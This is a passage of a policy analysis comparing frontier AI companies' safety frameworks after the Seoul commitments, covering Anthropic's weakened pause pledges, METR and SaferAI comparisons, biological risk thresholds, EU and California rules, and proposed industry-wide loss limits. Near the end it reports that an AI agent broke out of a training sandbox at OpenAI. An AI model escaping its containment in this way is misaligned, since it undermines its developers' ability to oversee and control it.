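Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, still contains some promises to delay. They apply to models that Anthropic considers "highly capable". A model meets this definition if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it coincides with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, to roughly double the previous pace, that Anthropic could plausibly attribute to automated research.

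Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can already make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic has made no promise to delay in the situation that worries it most, in which careless rivals are close behind.

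A model that could help a well-funded team cause an epidemic on the scale of COVID-19, but could not replace Anthropic's researchers, would cross a threshold in the policy without triggering either commitment to delay. For cases like this, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". In April 2026, five weeks after the rewrite, it added the point about pauses outside the two situations.

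Anthropic also changed how it decides whether to go ahead. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic can therefore continue even when it considers the overall risk from AI systems like its own to be high. The current policy omits the Seoul promise, in paragraph IV, to continue only if the residual risk is below the threshold.

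#### Whether the Seoul text allows the change

Anthropic can cite the clause that lets companies change their approaches if they publish their reasons. The clause applies to all eight paragraphs, including the pause pledge. Anthropic published its reasons and has kept a dated log of later changes.

On the other side, the clause refers to developments in the science, while Anthropic's main reason concerns competition, which already existed when it signed. The clause also covers approaches to meeting the agreed outcomes, and the first of those outcomes is to manage risks effectively. If the clause let companies drop any paragraph they liked, almost the only way to break the commitments would be to change policy without telling anyone. Anthropic probably stayed within the letter of the text, but it gave up the most demanding thing it had promised in Seoul, and allowing this is a weakness of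 the text.

Williams and Freund, who came round to a fairly favourable view of the new policy, still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have brought scrutiny, and an actual pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A risk report in which Anthropic acknowledges high risk and then justifies deployment is unlikely to have either effect. They add that many people had believed the old pledge was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. They also argue that if regulation is the real answer to careless rivals, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it does.

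One defence of Anthropic is that it lowered none of its existing safeguards, and that its risk reports cover models it uses only internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about. Another is that an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it would not keep. This second argument is reasonable as advice to Anthropic in 2026, but accepting it means admitting that the company may never have been willing to carry out the pause pledge, as governments announced it in 2024, on its own.

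### Retreat at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In a July 2026 Future of Life Institute report, a panel of seven outside experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's updated framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The report also says that Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta backslid on its pause commitments.

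The evidence is stronger for Anthropic and OpenAI than for Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic's own documents clearly show its change, and the report identifies the kind of exception OpenAI introduced. For the other two, the report gives the reviewers' conclusion but little of the wording behind it. Axios pointed out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. In December 2025, METR still found conditions for halting both development and deployment in all four companies' frameworks. Both findings can be true, because a company can keep a passage about pausing and add exceptions to it, and Anthropic, at least, made its biggest change after METR's finding.

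Under the Seoul text, a company that weakens its framework must publicly explain why, and this duty is easier to check than the pause pledge. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They argue that when a company publishes neither a change log nor its reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. Anthropic did better on this than the companies they had in mind.

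In Seoul, each company promised to stop if its own model became too dangerous, whatever the others did. By mid-2026 the leading developers were again speaking in favour of pauses, but ones that companies would make together. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. Each made this depend on well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

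## Did the frameworks become more alike, and was Seoul the reason?

The twelve published frameworks have a common outline but no common thresholds. Most of that outline is older than the Seoul commitments, which probably had more effect on how widely companies adopted it than on what it contained.

### The shared outline

In its December 2025 comparison, METR looked for nine elements in each framework. The table shows METR's counts next to the closest part of the Seoul text.

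| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from | Closest part of the Seoul text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | | Paragraph III |
| Accountability | 12 | | Paragraphs VI and VIII |
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 | | Opening clause on changes |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver | Paragraph III |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA | Paragraph II |
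| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA | Paragraph I |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA | Paragraph IV |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI | Paragraph IV |
| Drawing out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA | None directly; bears on paragraph I |

The last element matters because bad prompting or a lack of tools can make a model fail a test it could otherwise pass. A company that ignores this may conclude that a model is below a threshold that a determined user could get it to cross.

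Six frameworks contain all nine elements. Three of them, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, predate Seoul, and the other three, from Meta, G42 and Microsoft, first appeared just before the Paris deadline. Cohere's framework contains only four.

The gaps are mostly in paragraphs II and IV, the most demanding parts of the pledge. The threshold count may slightly understate compliance, because METR looked for capability thresholds, while the Seoul text also accepts thresholds based on risk or on how people use a model. NVIDIA, for example, sorts its models by capability, intended use and degree of autonomy, which might qualify.

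METR's list is also biased toward the earliest frameworks. All nine elements come from its August 2024 report on the first three, so the counts measure how closely later frameworks resemble those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2024 all three published frameworks had all nine elements, and by the end of 2025 six of twelve did. More companies were following the outline, but the published frameworks were on average less alike than when there were only three.

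The companies largely agree on which dangers to watch for. According to METR's list, all twelve frameworks except Cohere's cover biological or chemical weapons, and at least ten cover cyberattacks. Only six list AI that automates AI research. Besides chemical and biological weapons, ministers in Seoul had named models that evade human oversight as a danger, but only Google DeepMind, Naver, xAI and Magic list something close to it. Some companies have also moved in opposite directions. OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023 and later dropped it from its main categories, while the third version of Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation.

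### One model, four thresholds

Suppose a company finds that its new model gives significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make and release a known pathogen, but does not help a specialist. The table shows how four companies' biological thresholds, as METR excerpted them in December 2025, would apply to that model.

| Company | What the threshold describes | Result | Response |
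|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making or obtaining such weapons and using them | Crosses the lower of two thresholds | A set package of stronger security and deployment safeguards |
| OpenAI (version 2) | Meaningful help to novices in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | High, the lower of two levels | Security controls during development; safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment |
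| Microsoft | Meaningful help to a medium-skilled person, such as a science graduate, in developing and delivering a known threat | High, the third of four levels | The rating informs decisions about safeguards and deployment |
| G42 | Enabling someone with only introductory experience of biology to develop a biological weapon | Depends on the graduate's subject | "strict, proactive measures" |

All four companies worry about much the same thing, and at least three of them would treat this model as dangerous. But small changes to the example would lead them to classify it differently. If the model could help only biology graduates, it might stay below G42's threshold, because those graduates have more than introductory experience. If it also significantly lowered the barriers for people with little skill, Microsoft would raise its rating to critical, while OpenAI's would stay at high. OpenAI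 reserves critical for models that help experts create dangerous new threats or that can carry out the whole process without human intervention.

A model that could help someone make a pathogen but not release it would meet OpenAI's definition, though arguably not Anthropic's or Microsoft's, which also mention using or delivering the weapon. G42's threshold would not apply if the weapon were chemical.

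OpenAI compares the help a new model provides with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. This unusual choice is useful because a comparison with the tools of 2026 might show little extra help, since earlier AI models already provide much of it. Against the 2021 baseline, the same model can still cross the threshold. Meta does nearly the reverse by asking what its model "uniquely" enables.

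The responses are harder to compare. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to apply safeguards it had specified beforehand. OpenAI has to judge when a risk is sufficiently small, and G42's excerpted wording barely describes its strict measures. Apart from security controls, OpenAI requires safeguards against development risks only at the critical level, so it could also keep developing the model.

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records further changes to its thresholds for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. Those changes concern more advanced abilities than the ones in this example. Anthropic had already switched on the stronger safeguards in 2025 and promised not to weaken its existing protections, so its response to such a model is probably unchanged.

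### What the SaferAI scores measure

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave the twelve frameworks scores from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion.

A company's total measures how far its framework is from SaferAI's ideal, so it is weak evidence of how similar that framework is to another company's. Two frameworks could both score 18% without sharing any good practices.

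The peer ceiling, the score a framework would get by copying the best company on each criterion, is more informative. If all twelve frameworks were identical, the ceiling would equal every company's score. It is 17 points above even Anthropic's, so other companies must do better than Anthropic on many criteria, and good practices are spread across the industry. The ceiling doesn't measure how different a typical pair of frameworks is, though, because one unusually good company on each criterion is enough to raise it.

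| Area | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% | 17% |

Companies fall furthest short of the best available practice in governance, where they could borrow from other industries. METR found a passage on accountability in all twelve frameworks, but seven of them scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive for risk. Companies can therefore address the same topic in their frameworks but make very different promises.

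The companies are closer together on risk analysis because none of them does it well. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also scored near zero on looking for dangers not yet identified.

These scores involve judgement and measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. They also describe one moment, so they cannot show by themselves whether the frameworks were converging.

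### Where the similarities came from

The Seoul commitments do not name any particular danger, yet nearly every framework covers biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Companies must have taken that content from somewhere else, and their vocabulary suggests they drew on other companies' frameworks. Microsoft rates risks as low, medium, high or critical, the same four grades that OpenAI introduced in 2023. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" resemble Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". None of these terms appears in the Seoul commitments.

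Anthropic's wording also seems to have spread. Its October 2024 policy set a threshold for models that help someone "with a basic technical background", as *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* explains. The second version of OpenAI's framework defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, uses almost the same phrase in a technical report's example of a dangerous capability. The Forum adds that such a capability would pose "intolerable" risk without enough safeguards, which is close to the Seoul definition of a threshold.

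Shared labels such as Microsoft's four grades are easier to explain by copying than by independent work, though companies could have reached similar wording independently because they consult many of the same specialists about the same dangers.

METR had proposed this kind of policy in 2023, before any company had one. Its August 2024 comparison gave companies with a February 2025 deadline a list of headings, with excerpts from three existing frameworks under each. The Frontier Model Forum published a similar analysis in 2024, according to Stelling and colleagues. It is difficult to say how much either document mattered, because METR's list described the early frameworks, so a company that followed it would have ended up with much the same outline as one that copied Anthropic.

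The main evidence for Seoul's influence is timing. Five of the original signatories published their frameworks in the last days before the Paris summit or on its opening day. G42 is perhaps the best example of a company that would not have published one without the pledge. It had no published framework beforehand, did not help found the Forum, and produced a framework with all nine of METR's elements by the deadline.

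Seoul's influence on the content looks weaker. If companies had modeled their frameworks on the Seoul text, the frameworks should be strongest where the text is most specific. Paragraph II calls for each company to explain which risks it considers intolerable and give examples, but the companies' definitions of tolerable risk are among the weakest parts of their frameworks. SaferAI's standard is somewhat stricter than Seoul's because it requires a probability and a severity of harm, but a company that had followed paragraph II closely should still have earned more than a quarter of the marks.

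### The EU Code of Practice and SB 53

The EU Code of Practice and SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, are legal rules that now push companies in the same direction. Both date from 2025, after most of the twelve companies had published their first frameworks, so they can explain later revisions but not why the first frameworks were alike.

The EU Code is more specific than the Seoul text. It names four risks that signatories must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. This keeps the company from running out of thresholds as its models improve.

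The third version of Google DeepMind's framework covers all four risks, which is consistent with the Code having influenced it. The second version of OpenAI's has no category for manipulation or for loss of control as such. The Code may have had more effect than is visible in the public frameworks, because companies can satisfy it with a document that only the EU's AI Office reads.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers specified topics, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk and the models it uses internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less, because "we may consider pausing" is much harder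 to violate than "we will pause".

Both sets of rules let each company decide where to set its thresholds. If every company complied fully, the frameworks would cover more of the same topics, and the EU's measurable tiers would make them easier to compare, but one company could still set its tier for biological weapons well above another's.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models was due to begin on 2 August 2026. In the United States, OpenAI had proposed a federal framework in June that would build on SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Two members of Congress were circulating a draft bill at the time.

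In September, six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments made another voluntary pledge. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA had agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal duties, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

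If the companies carry out the accord, it could make them more alike in governance, where SaferAI found the widest gap. It would also make the cause of any further convergence harder to identify, since the same companies would be following commitments or rules from Seoul, Brussels, California and the White House at once.

### Companies that did not sign

If Seoul caused companies to write frameworks, signatories should have them more often than similar companies that never signed. At first sight they do, since all twelve companies in METR's December 2025 count are signatories, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, two major Chinese developers that did not sign, are absent from it.

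But Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax did sign, and they are absent too. Among these five Chinese companies, signing made no visible difference. Outside China, twelve of the seventeen signatories have a framework, but companies already inclined to write one were probably also more willing to sign. Three of the twelve had published theirs before the pledge existed. Seoul may have had an effect, but we can't tell much about its size from this comparison.

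### Proposals for shared limits

In late 2026 leading companies began to discuss common thresholds directly. In September, OpenAI called for common measurements in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. On 23 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki wanted the whole industry to adopt limits, with perplexity as a shared measure.

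Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten each time, its perplexity is 10, and if it improves to one in five, that falls to 5. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss, which falls here from about 2.3 to 1.6. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree on a series of limits based on loss and other measurements, and each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

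Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that companies need shared rules so that careful ones do not fall behind. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI said it had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a training sandbox (a closed-off environment), and that the pause had hurt it competitively. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

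Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He also wrote that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code.

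Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training, and loss alone would have barely reflected it. A model could therefore stay under a limit on loss and still cross every biological threshold in the frameworks.

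Mowshowitz also pointed out that companies cut text into pieces differently and train on different data, so their scores are not directly comparable. To share a limit, two companies would have to test their models on the same text in the same way. More than two and a half years after Seoul, OpenAI and Anthropic were still discussing what a common threshold should measure.
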